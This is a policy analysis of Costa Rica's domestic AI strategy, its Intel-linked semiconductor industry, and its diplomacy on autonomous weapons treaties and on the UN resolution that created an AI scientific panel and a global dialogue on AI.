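# Costa Rica's AI policy at home and its diplomacy on AI and autonomous weapons

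## Costa Rica's disarmament record, AI commitments and chip industry

Costa Rica is a Central American republic of about five million people with a small, open economy. Since 2023 its diplomats have played prominent roles in international talks on artificial intelligence (AI). The country hosted the first regional conference on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 it and Spain led the negotiation of a United Nations resolution that created a scientific panel and a yearly global dialogue on AI. At home, the government is implementing a national AI strategy for 2024–2027, the Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ENIA), while legislators consider several bills to regulate the technology. What difference Costa Rica's diplomatic leadership made is hard to show, but it depends partly on what the country already had when the talks began: seven decades without an army, some voluntary promises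 about AI, and an unusually close tie to one American chip company.

### From the abolition of the army to the nuclear ban treaty

On 1 December 1948, a few months after a short civil war, the head of the governing junta, José Figueres Ferrer, announced the abolition of the army. A constituent assembly approved an article abolishing it in the new constitution on 31 October 1949, according to The Tico Times' *Dec 1 1948 Costa Rica's Peaceful Revolution* (2023), and a Civil Guard took over public order. Ideas for Peace's *December 1st, Day of the Abolition of the Army, Costa Rica* credits the article to Fernando Lara Bustamante, a former congressman who had once proposed eliminating the military budget and who got the text into the constitution through friends in the assembly. The article abolishes the army "as a permanent institution" but still allows the country to raise forces for national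 defence or under an agreement among the states of the Americas.

Eguizábal, in *Why Did Costa Rica Really Abolish Its Military?*, argues that the country abolished its army for political reasons, not out of pacifism. The economic effects seem to have been good. Abarca and Ramirez Varas (2025), in *A farewell to arms*, compared the country with a "synthetic" Costa Rica, a weighted combination of other countries used to estimate how it would have grown otherwise. They estimate that income per head grew by an average of 2.28% a year between 1950 and 2010, against 1.46% for the synthetic version, and they point to heavy spending on infrastructure, education and health and to a constitution that limited executive power. Their estimate covers the end of the civil war and the end of the army together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of abolishing the army.

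Costa Rica has built on its lack of an army to specialize in disarmament diplomacy. It belongs to all seven of the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Costa Rica*, and has belonged since 1969 to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. Its most visible role came in 2017, with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could pursue a treaty in a similar way.

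In 2015 and 2016 Costa Rica and 126 other states, together a majority of the world's countries, endorsed a pledge to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. In 2016 Costa Rica co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution that gave states a mandate to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to *Costa Rica*, published by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that lobbied for the treaty. Elayne Whyte Gómez, then Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, became president of the negotiating conference, a job that consists largely of finding out what delegations can accept and turning it into text. The formal talks lasted only four weeks. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2017) describes months of consultations, followed by two rounds of negotiation under severe time pressure and with some contentious debate.

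Every nuclear-armed state boycotted the negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. The Netherlands was the only NATO ally to take part, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*. On 7 July 2017 the treaty was first announced as adopted by consensus, but the Netherlands asked for a formal vote to put its "no" on the record, according to PassBlue's *At the UN, a New Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Is Adopted* (2017). The vote was 122 to one, with Singapore abstaining. Among other things, the treaty forbids states to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*. Costa Rica signed it on 20 September 2017 and ratified it on 5 July 2018, the eleventh state to join. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

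In its closing statement, which ICAN reproduces, Costa Rica argued that countries without nuclear weapons had both the legitimacy to create the legal framework and enough political influence "to move processes forward". The vote partly supports this claim, since a conference with a president from a small state and a mandate from a majority of states produced a treaty. It is unclear how much of this was due to Whyte Gómez, because most of the participating states had wanted a ban before the conference opened. The treaty also binds only the states that join it, and the nuclear-armed states had refused even to attend the conference.

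### Autonomous weapons, and the difference between consensus and a vote

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area and dives on whatever its sensors match to the profile of a radar or a tank. Whoever launches it does not know exactly what it will hit or when. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and chooses what to strike is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its software.

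Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most of the work takes place in its Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is a meeting of states, open to all the convention's parties. The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice one state can block a new protocol, the mandate to start negotiating one, or a paragraph in a report.

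The UN General Assembly in New York has no such rule. Its committee for disarmament, the First Committee, includes every UN member and can pass a resolution by majority vote, after which the full Assembly votes on it. States that object can be outvoted, but a resolution of this kind doesn't oblige any state to give up a weapon. The Assembly can use one to set up talks, ask the Secretary-General for a report or, as it did in 2016, call a conference to negotiate a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it.

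The United States, Russia and China all belong to the CCW, so a protocol adopted there would have their consent, but any of them can block one. A majority in the UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty without them, but the main producers may ignore it. Costa Rica has worked in both forums. The 2017 precedent shows why the Assembly appeals to a country with no weapons to bargain with, and why many governments hesitate to move negotiations out of the CCW.

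### Who makes AI policy, and what Costa Rica has promised

The foreign ministry conducts the negotiations at the UN, while the Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications (MICITT) is responsible for domestic AI policy. MICITT's directorate for research, development and innovation led the design and launch of the ENIA, according to the end-of-term report by Avalos Elizondo (2026), *Informe final de gestión*. The Legislative Assembly, a single chamber of 57 deputies, passes statutes and must approve treaties before the country can ratify them. Each bill has a numbered file, or expediente. The OECD's *Understanding the policy and regulatory landscape* describes how the foreign trade ministry (COMEX) came to coordinate all semiconductor policy, an arrangement the OECD welcomed.

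Costa Rica's earliest international commitment on AI is to the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that sets policy standards. The OECD's 36 members adopted the principles on 22 May 2019, and six non-members signed up the same day: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019). Costa Rica, which joined the OECD in 2021, was already negotiating its entry in 2019, so signing probably did not hurt its candidacy.

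The text, OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has two halves. One half contains five values for everyone who builds or runs AI systems:

- inclusive growth and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and privacy
- transparency
- robustness and safety
- accountability

The other half is addressed to governments, which should invest in research and open datasets and help people get access to data and computing power. They should also consider controlled environments for testing AI systems, review whether existing rules fit the technology, train workers and support those it displaces, and cooperate on technical standards and ways to measure progress. Ministers revised the text in May 2024, adding among other things that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm.

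Much of the OECD recommendation is worded as what "governments should consider". OECD recommendations are political commitments that adherents are expected to do their best to meet, but they are not legally binding. A government can satisfy much of this one with a strategy document. By mid-2025, 47 countries and the European Union had adhered to it, so adherence does little to set Costa Rica apart.

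Costa Rica's more individual contribution is the toolkit meant to make the principles usable. In June 2025 it chaired the OECD's annual meeting of ministers, as OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2025 MCM* (2025) records, and the plan for the toolkit went before that meeting. OECD's *Scoping Note for an AI Policy Toolkit to Support Economies* (2025) describes two online parts. In the self-assessment, officials pick the problems they face from a list and grade the measures they already have. Where the grades are low, the implementation guidance offers policy options and examples from comparable countries. The guidance focuses primarily on emerging and developing economies, which often lack the money, infrastructure and skills that the principles assume.

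Accounts differ on whose project the toolkit was. Digital Watch's session summary, *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*, calls it an initiative led by Costa Rica, while the scoping note assigns its development to the OECD secretariat. When the toolkit came out in June 2026, the OECD said in a post on its website that Costa Rica had hosted one of four design workshops, and thanked Italy, France, Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, among others, for their help. It is fair to say that Costa Rica promoted the toolkit, and it may be fair to say that it led the political effort. It is too early to judge the toolkit, because the OECD proposes in the same post to assess it by the policies it helps to shape, and to look for concrete cases within a year.

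In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a parallel set of standards, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It is also non-binding. In December 2022 UNESCO launched two instruments for putting it into practice. Governments use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to work out where they stand on matters such as law, education and infrastructure. The Ethical Impact Assessment covers the effects of particular AI systems.

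MICITT tied its national strategy to the recommendation early on. In March 2023, The Tico Times' *In Central America, Costa Rica will be the first country to implement* (2023) reported a letter of commitment in which the ministry and UNESCO agreed to develop a national AI policy, hold workshops and identify AI projects. The newspaper's list does not include a readiness assessment. The strategy was due in August 2023, but the version that MICITT (2024) published is dated 24 October 2024, fourteen months late. It acknowledges both UNESCO and the OECD. UN support has continued since then. A 2026 MICITT presentation mentions a UN Development Programme tool for diagnosing a country's AI sector and an online course on AI in government from UNESCO and Oxford.

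Costa Rica has not signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the one binding treaty on AI that it could have signed. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, Costa Rica helped to draft it, as did Argentina, Australia, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Israel and Uruguay have since signed. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which runs to June 2026, lists 21 signatories, and Costa Rica is not among them.

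Unlike the OECD and UNESCO texts, the convention would oblige Costa Rica to assess the risks of AI systems, tell people when they are dealing with one, and give those affected a way to challenge its decisions. Costa Rica's own AI bills are still in the legislature, which is a reason to wait, though waiting is somewhat inconsistent with its calls for other governments to accept binding rules on weapons. Joining would not have advanced those rules, because the convention does not apply to national defence.

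### Intel and the chip industry

Costa Rica's other claim to a place in the AI economy is its chip industry. Engineers design a chip, and a fabrication plant etches the design onto silicon wafers. A plant for assembly, testing and packaging then cuts up the wafers, mounts each chip in a casing with electrical contacts and checks that it works. Intel's factory in Costa Rica did this last step, and the company has also employed engineers there. It never fabricated wafers in the country, a step that needs the most expensive factories in the world. Building AI models takes researchers, data and large computing centres full of finished chips, so a country can package processors for those centres and still have no capacity to train a model of its own.

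Intel decided on the plant in 1997, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Intel to Cut 1,500 Jobs as It Shutters Costa Rica Plant*, and arrived in 1998. The site is in Belén, near the capital, where the government held its conference on autonomous weapons in 2023. The plant had a large effect on an economy that had depended mainly on farming. Microchips made up 36% of total exports in 2000 and still made up over 20%, worth about $2.4 billion, in 2013, according to The Tico Times' *Intel to close Costa Rica chip assembly plant, lay off 1,500 workers* (2014). Export figures overstate the value added by this kind of work, since the value of a finished processor includes that of the imported wafer.

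That article appeared on 8 April 2014, the day Intel announced that it would close assembly and testing within six months and move the work to Asia. The closure left 1,500 people without jobs. Engineering and design stayed, and by the end of the year Intel had 1,550 employees in the country, down from 2,800 in April, according to QCostarica's *Intel Completes Its Layoffs in Costa Rica*. Anabel González, then foreign trade minister, attributed the decision to a global plan and denied that electricity prices or the recent election influenced it.

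Intel then returned, investing about $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2023, according to Naranjo's *Intel to close Costa Rica assembly plant* (2025). Intel's *Reporte de impacto a la comunidad* (2024) gives a lower figure, over $1.25 billion "in recent years", along with more than 1,800 hires. Naranjo calculates that Costa Rica's exports of "transformation services", the fees for processing goods that belong to someone else, rose from an average of $114 million a year to $750 million a year in the two years after the reinvestment. These fees are not comparable with the $2.4 billion figure for 2013, which counted the whole value of the chips.

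The return coincided with a change in American policy. The CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidises chip production in the United States, also gave the State Department $500 million over five years for an International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. The fund was meant partly to expand assembly, testing and packaging in friendly countries, so that chips from new American factories would not all have to pass through East Asia. On 14 July 2023 Costa Rica became the first of six partners under the fund. fDi Intelligence lists the others as Mexico, Panama, the Philippines, Vietnam and Indonesia.

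The partnership paid mostly for study and training. It started with a review of the country's chip industry, regulations, workforce and infrastructure, according to EMSNow's *New Partnership with Costa Rica to Explore Semiconductor Supply Chain Opportunities*. The State Department then awarded $13.8 million from the fund to Arizona State University, which signed a memorandum of understanding with MICITT in February 2024, as ASU News' *Department of State and ASU announce new initiative* (2024) reported. The programme also included other countries, so the $13.8 million does not show how much Costa Rica received. Companies pledged more than $47 million of their own money for equipment, software, curricula and training, according to A.M. Costa Rica. In July 2024 the U.S. Department of State (2024) added a scheme with the Inter-American Development Bank to build up chip packaging and testing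 in Mexico, Panama and Costa Rica. COMEX produced an 84-page plan, *Costa Rica Semiconductores Hoja de Ruta* (2024).

A year later Intel, the main employer, announced its second exit from chip assembly and testing in Costa Rica. On 24 July 2025 its chief executive told staff that the company would move this work to larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia. The letter, Tan (2025), *Steps in the Right Direction*, also announced the cancellation of projects in Germany and Poland and a cut of about 15% to Intel's workforce, so the move again had more to do with Intel's finances than with anything Costa Rica had done. Engineering teams and corporate functions stayed in the country. Intel had employed over 3,400 people there in 2024. Nearshore Americas expected thousands of job losses in *Intel to Downscale Manufacturing in Costa Rica, Axing Thousands of Jobs*, while a deputy from the governing party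 put the layoffs at 800.

Some of the work went to Vietnam, another of the fund's partners. According to *Intel relocates key assembly and testing lines to Ho Chi Minh City*, from the city's investment agency, ITPC, the lines from Costa Rica will package chips for data-centre servers. Training money could prepare a workforce, but it gave neither the US nor the Costa Rican government any control over where Intel put its machines.

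The government has kept to the same course in 2026 and moved closer to the United States. On 26 June Costa Rica joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of allied countries that coordinates supply chains for semiconductors, AI and other critical technologies. Murillo (2026) reports in *País se une a iniciativa para fortalecer desarrollo de tecnologías* that the foreign minister, Manuel Tovar, led the negotiations and headed the delegation in Washington, with officials from COMEX and MICITT. Ministers spoke of investment, good jobs and economic security, but Murillo mentions no sum of money or new plant. In October the trade promotion agency, PROCOMER (2026), sought chip investors at the SEMICON West trade fair in San Francisco. In November a new scheme, Skill Forward, opened applications for specialised training to companies and workers, according to Murillo (2026) in *Iniciativa busca capacitar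 personal en industria de semiconductores y alta tecnología*.

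## The Belén Communiqué and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Costa Rica first sought a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva, within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2021 it belonged to an informal Group of 10, made up of seven Latin American countries, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Palestine. The group wanted a new protocol that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

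In 2022 Costa Rica signed three papers for the Group of Governmental Experts. The broadest, from 23 states, set out considerations for the experts' future work (Argentina and others, 2022). The *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Argentina and others, 2022) proposed that the experts first record what they agreed on and then recommend negotiations on a binding instrument. The third was a complete draft treaty.

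### The draft protocol of 2022

Costa Rica, six other Latin American countries, the Philippines, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Sierra Leone submitted *Draft Protocol VI* (Argentina et al., 2022). Its central idea is meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. Governments dispute what this requires in practice. The draft divides it into judgment and intervention. A person must decide on the use of the weapon, and operators must be able to supervise it, redirect it and call it off. A circling munition might meet this standard if its crew chose the area and could still abort the attack, but it would probably fail if it kept searching for targets after losing its radio link.

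The main ban covers systems that are designed to attack outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the ban applies only to weapons that meet both conditions, so one that worked without human control but reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians could arguably escape it. The next clause closes most of this gap by requiring states to keep meaningful human control throughout the life of any weapon with autonomous functions. There is no separate ban on weapons that target people, which the Group of 10 had wanted a year earlier.

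States would also have to review new and modified weapons for legality, including changes that result from a system's own learning. They would have to register and track autonomous weapons, guard them against hacking and theft, and avoid datasets that perpetuate racial or gender bias. The draft relies on national laws, annual reports and consultations for compliance, and does not provide for inspectors.

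Costa Rica was one of nine countries that the Philippines joined in drafting the text, according to the Philippine Mission in Geneva, which presents the draft as evidence of the Philippines' own commitment. The draft got no further. Russia and a few other military powers had repeatedly blocked proposals to start negotiations since 2021, according to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article by two Human Rights Watch staff members who campaign for a treaty. The last substantive agreement in the CCW, a set of guiding principles, dated from 2019.

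### The conference in Belén

A regional meeting offered Costa Rica a way around the deadlock, because the military powers could attend as observers but not block the outcome. Shortly before the meeting, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, then vice-minister for multilateral affairs, told a gathering of campaigners, "We cannot wait any longer," according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*.

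The government held the conference in Belén on 23 and 24 February 2023. It organised the event with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation, according to *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength*, from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. Thirteen states from outside the region sent observers, including the United States, Russia, France, Germany and Japan. Speakers included Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

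Spoljaric Egger (2023), in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, gave the delegates a reason to think they could succeed where talks in Geneva had not. She said many of their governments had played an essential part in the nuclear ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, and had helped stop the CCW from adopting weaker rules that would have undermined the existing ban on cluster munitions.

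In the resulting Belén Communiqué, the states agreed to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Such a treaty could ban some systems outright, such as those that nobody can meaningfully control, and limit how armed forces use the rest. The states called meaningful human control "paramount" to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and to keep individuals accountable and states responsible. They also invoked the Martens Clause, an old provision of humanitarian law that appeals to the principles of humanity and the public conscience.

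The communiqué sets no timetable or roadmap, and it mentions both the CCW and "other multilateral fora" without choosing between them. It commits governments to promote a negotiation, which they can do by giving speeches.

The communiqué was still much stronger than two other statements of the same month, neither of which called for new law. On 16 February the United States proposed a declaration of non-binding guidelines for military AI. On the same day the Netherlands, which had just co-hosted a conference with South Korea, issued a "call to action" on responsible military AI and later listed 57 countries as supporters.

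Reports differ on how many states endorsed the communiqué. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints* gives Spoljaric Egger's later figure of 33. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) reports that 33 states issued the call but 29 took part, and it names the 29. Of the 33 independent states in Latin America and the Caribbean, its list omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Thirty-three is probably the number of states in the region, and 29 the number that sent delegations. The other four may have endorsed the text separately, but The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons* reports that all 33 were represented at the meeting, which contradicts the list. Twenty-nine is the safer figure for the number of governments that took part.

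### Whether to leave the CCW

Campaigners valued the conference partly because it took place outside the CCW. Richard Moyes directs Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law. In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, Moyes (2023) argued that the meeting made it normal to work on the issue elsewhere and brought in Caribbean states that had no seat at the CCW. The Just Security article goes further and urges governments to move the talks to a forum that decides by vote. It notes that states negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions in independent conferences, and the nuclear ban through the General Assembly, each in 15 months or less.

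Russia and the United Kingdom have argued the opposite. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate called the CCW the best possible platform and said discussion elsewhere was counterproductive. The British delegate stressed the need for legal, military and technical expertise and for a way forward with broad support. An automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is the source for both statements.

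Russia has an obvious interest in a forum where it holds a veto, but that does not make its argument wrong. A ban that Russia rejects may be hard even for its neighbours to keep. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia. However, twelve years of talks that included the military powers had produced no binding rule. A treaty without them could at least bind its members and make the weapons harder to defend in public. Which of these concerns matters more depends on whether the military powers would ever accept a strong rule inside the CCW, and so far they have not.

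Costa Rica has not chosen between the two routes to a treaty. In September 2025 it was one of 39 CCW parties that endorsed Brazil and others' *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Two months later it joined a working paper, Brazil and others (2025), in which 44 states said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". This is consistent with the communiqué, which left both routes open.

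Other regions held similar meetings. The Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in Port of Spain in September 2023, the Philippines hosted an Indo-Pacific meeting in Manila that December, and West African states issued a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Austria held a worldwide conference in Vienna the same month. The Philippines and Sierra Leone had already worked with Costa Rica when they co-authored the 2022 draft protocol, and Belén probably gave them a format to copy. Belén did not influence every later meeting, since the ICRC was already referring to a planned conference in Luxembourg less than two weeks after it.

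### The General Assembly and Costa Rica's own position

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Costa Rica contributed three times. The UN Secretary-General's report lists it in a joint reply from 22 Latin American and Iberian states. A reprint of the report's contents by WFUNA (2025), the World Federation of United Nations Associations, also lists a reply from Costa Rica alone and another with 13 partners, including the Philippines, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The coalition behind the draft protocol had largely stayed together.

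A second resolution, in December 2024, led to two days of informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Maritza Chan-Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in New York, spoke at the opening after the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). She was then chairing the First Committee and co-leading the talks on the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. The chair of the First Committee runs its meetings and is expected to be impartial, so the post gave her more visibility than control over the outcome. Costa Rica's delegation argued its own case in five of the six thematic sessions, on law, humanitarian effects, security, ethics and regional conferences.

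Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups, saw these consultations as a turning point because every UN member could take part. That October, Costa Rica was one of 21 original sponsors of the year's draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Another ten states became sponsors later.

Costa Rica has consistently called for a treaty, but its statements differ on what the treaty should forbid. On 8 October 2025, Chan-Valverde (2025) told the First Committee that time was running out to adopt a binding instrument. She wanted prohibitions and regulations for systems that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which is close to the wording agreed in Belén. Two weeks later, Chan-Valverde (2025) called for binding instruments to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons systems" and said that decisions on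 lethal force must never be left to algorithms. Taken strictly, the second statement would rule out some weapons that a treaty based on regulation would allow, such as a defensive system that fires at incoming aircraft within limits its operators set.

On 9 April 2026 another Costa Rican diplomat, Pizarro Campos (2026), told the UN Disarmament Commission, which discusses disarmament but does not negotiate treaties, that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without "effective and verifiable human control". Requiring verifiable control goes further than the 2022 draft did, but Pizarro Campos did not propose a way to verify it. The same drone can often fly with either a pilot or software choosing each target, and an outsider cannot tell which by looking at it. Verifying human control would require access to the software or to records of each strike, both of which armed forces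 guard closely.

He also argued that humanitarian law already demands such control. But Russia's delegate argued in September 2026 that because existing law fully applies, there is no convincing case for new restrictions, and each state should decide for itself how to exercise control. Costa Rica argues that AI raises questions the law has not settled, so governments need to agree on what the law requires.

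### The negotiations of 2026

When the CCW experts met in March 2026, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had been revising a "rolling text" of elements for an instrument since 2024. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. At the March session the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The difference is substantial because an officer can use judgement and care in deciding to launch a weapon and then have no means of stopping it.

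Many delegations objected to the American wording, and support for negotiations grew. By early September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, had backed negotiations based on the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The total includes states that had joined the 2025 statements, such as Costa Rica.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, and requires human judgement and control to ensure their use is lawful. It also covers accountability and ways to reduce risk.

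States made concessions to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged them to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that a weaker text would undo their progress. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost. The draft the experts had at the start of the week already lacked a ban on systems that target people directly, which the ICRC (2026) wanted in any future treaty.

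On 29 October the First Committee adopted the year's resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), 5 against and 9 abstentions. The vote overstates support for a treaty, since a government can vote for a resolution without wanting binding rules. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026).

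The CCW's Review Conference, a five-yearly meeting of all its parties, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words.

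Before dawn on 21 November they settled on a weaker mandate, which gives experts two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. The conference's Swiss chair called it a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was disappointing but could have been much worse. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to develop an instrument instead of just formulating elements of one, as before, but any state can still prevent it from being binding.

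Supporters of a treaty have one route left that a majority can start. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 of the CCW allows any party to propose a new protocol, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that backed negotiations would be enough if they all kept their support. But Article 8 also provides for adopting a protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so a single state might still be able to block the protocol at the adoption stage.

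### How far Costa Rica led

At the Belén conference, the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippine Statement for the High-Level Segment* credited Latin America, "under the leadership of Costa Rica", with leading global efforts. Even allowing for a guest's politeness to its host, the description is reasonable for early 2023, because Costa Rica called the meeting and almost the whole region agreed on a demand that the United States and Russia opposed.

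The description of Costa Rica as a leader of the campaign is harder to defend for 2026. Costa Rica was not one of the seven states that led the push for a one-year negotiation, although Brazil, Mexico and Panama were. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for Stop Killer Robots, recorded contributions from 49 countries at the March session and named the 26 that spoke five times or more. Those 26 include Brazil, Mexico, Cuba, Colombia and Panama, but not Costa Rica.

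The count is a weak measure of influence, since Russia spoke most often and was trying to prevent a treaty. Costa Rica's absence from the 26 also doesn't mean it was silent, because a country that spoke four times would not appear among them. Small delegations often work through joint statements, and Costa Rica had already endorsed the one that formed the basis of the push for negotiations. But Brazil delivered that statement and its update in September 2026, and by then Brazil and Austria were doing much of the public work to keep the coalition united.

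## The UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of goals and commitments on digital technology annexed to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. They committed to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology's opportunities and risks, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to bring governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Compact did not specify how large the panel would be, who would choose its members or what the dialogue should produce.

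That November Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, appointed ambassadors Maritza Chan-Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain to lead negotiations on those details, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators* (2025). Chan-Valverde was also chairing the First Committee at the time. In June 2024 she had presided over a UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms that ended in consensus, according to UNA-NYC's *Ambassador Maritza Chan*.

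As co-facilitators, the two ambassadors had considerable influence but little formal power. Co-facilitators call the meetings, find out what each delegation wants, write the drafts and judge when a text is ready for the Assembly. Writing the drafts gives them influence because delegations argue mostly about the wording in front of them. But they cannot adopt a text themselves, and any state can reject their compromise or call for a vote. They also work for the whole membership, so they can't openly push their own government's position.

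### From the first consultation to the silence procedure

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) invited delegations to give their initial views on 17 January 2025. According to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, the co-facilitators met outside groups on 18 February and governments again the next day, and on 28 February they issued an "elements paper" summarizing what they had heard. The first full text, or zero draft, followed on 19 March. Delegations went through it five times between 1 April and 12 May. The first revision came out three days later, followed by others on 4 June, 24 June and 17 July.

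The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called the fourth revision the "final draft" and placed it under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. Under this procedure, a text stands unless a state objects by the deadline, so governments do not have to endorse it openly.

A fifth revision replaced the fourth on 1 August. The resolution the Assembly adopted on 26 August differs from the fourth revision on who may influence the choice of experts and on what the dialogue should lead to. At least one government probably objected to the fourth revision.

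### Who chooses the experts

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed open nominations under a selection committee but gave no number of members. Under the zero draft, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the UN Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the panel's work, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to it.

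The first revision replaced this with a single 40-member panel. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose the panel's members. Governments would elect half of the committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the rest.

The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, removed the committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that works on human rights and technology, called this draft a "clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments. It also objected that the draft had reduced outside groups' role in the dialogue to a single plenary segment.

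The panel's independence from governments was contentious throughout, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger role in nominations and some way to guide the panel's administration. Iran went further and argued that member states should keep firm authority over the selection of experts.

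The late changes to the draft favoured governments. The second and third revisions told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates from member states and to other nominations. The fourth dropped this phrase and a limit of two experts per nationality. The adopted text restored both, but applied "due consideration" only to member states' candidates. The Group of 77 (2025), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, had insisted on "meaningful participation in nomination processes", so the changes were probably meant at least partly for its members.

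### What the panel may write about

The elements paper proposed a panel that would do horizon scanning, give "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies and start research on gaps in countries' capacity. By the second revision, the panel's task was to synthesise and analyse existing research in one yearly summary report, which had to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The final resolution kept that wording. The panel can report that a safeguard often fails, for instance, but it should not tell governments to require a different one. It may also publish shorter thematic briefs, which could still serve as warnings.

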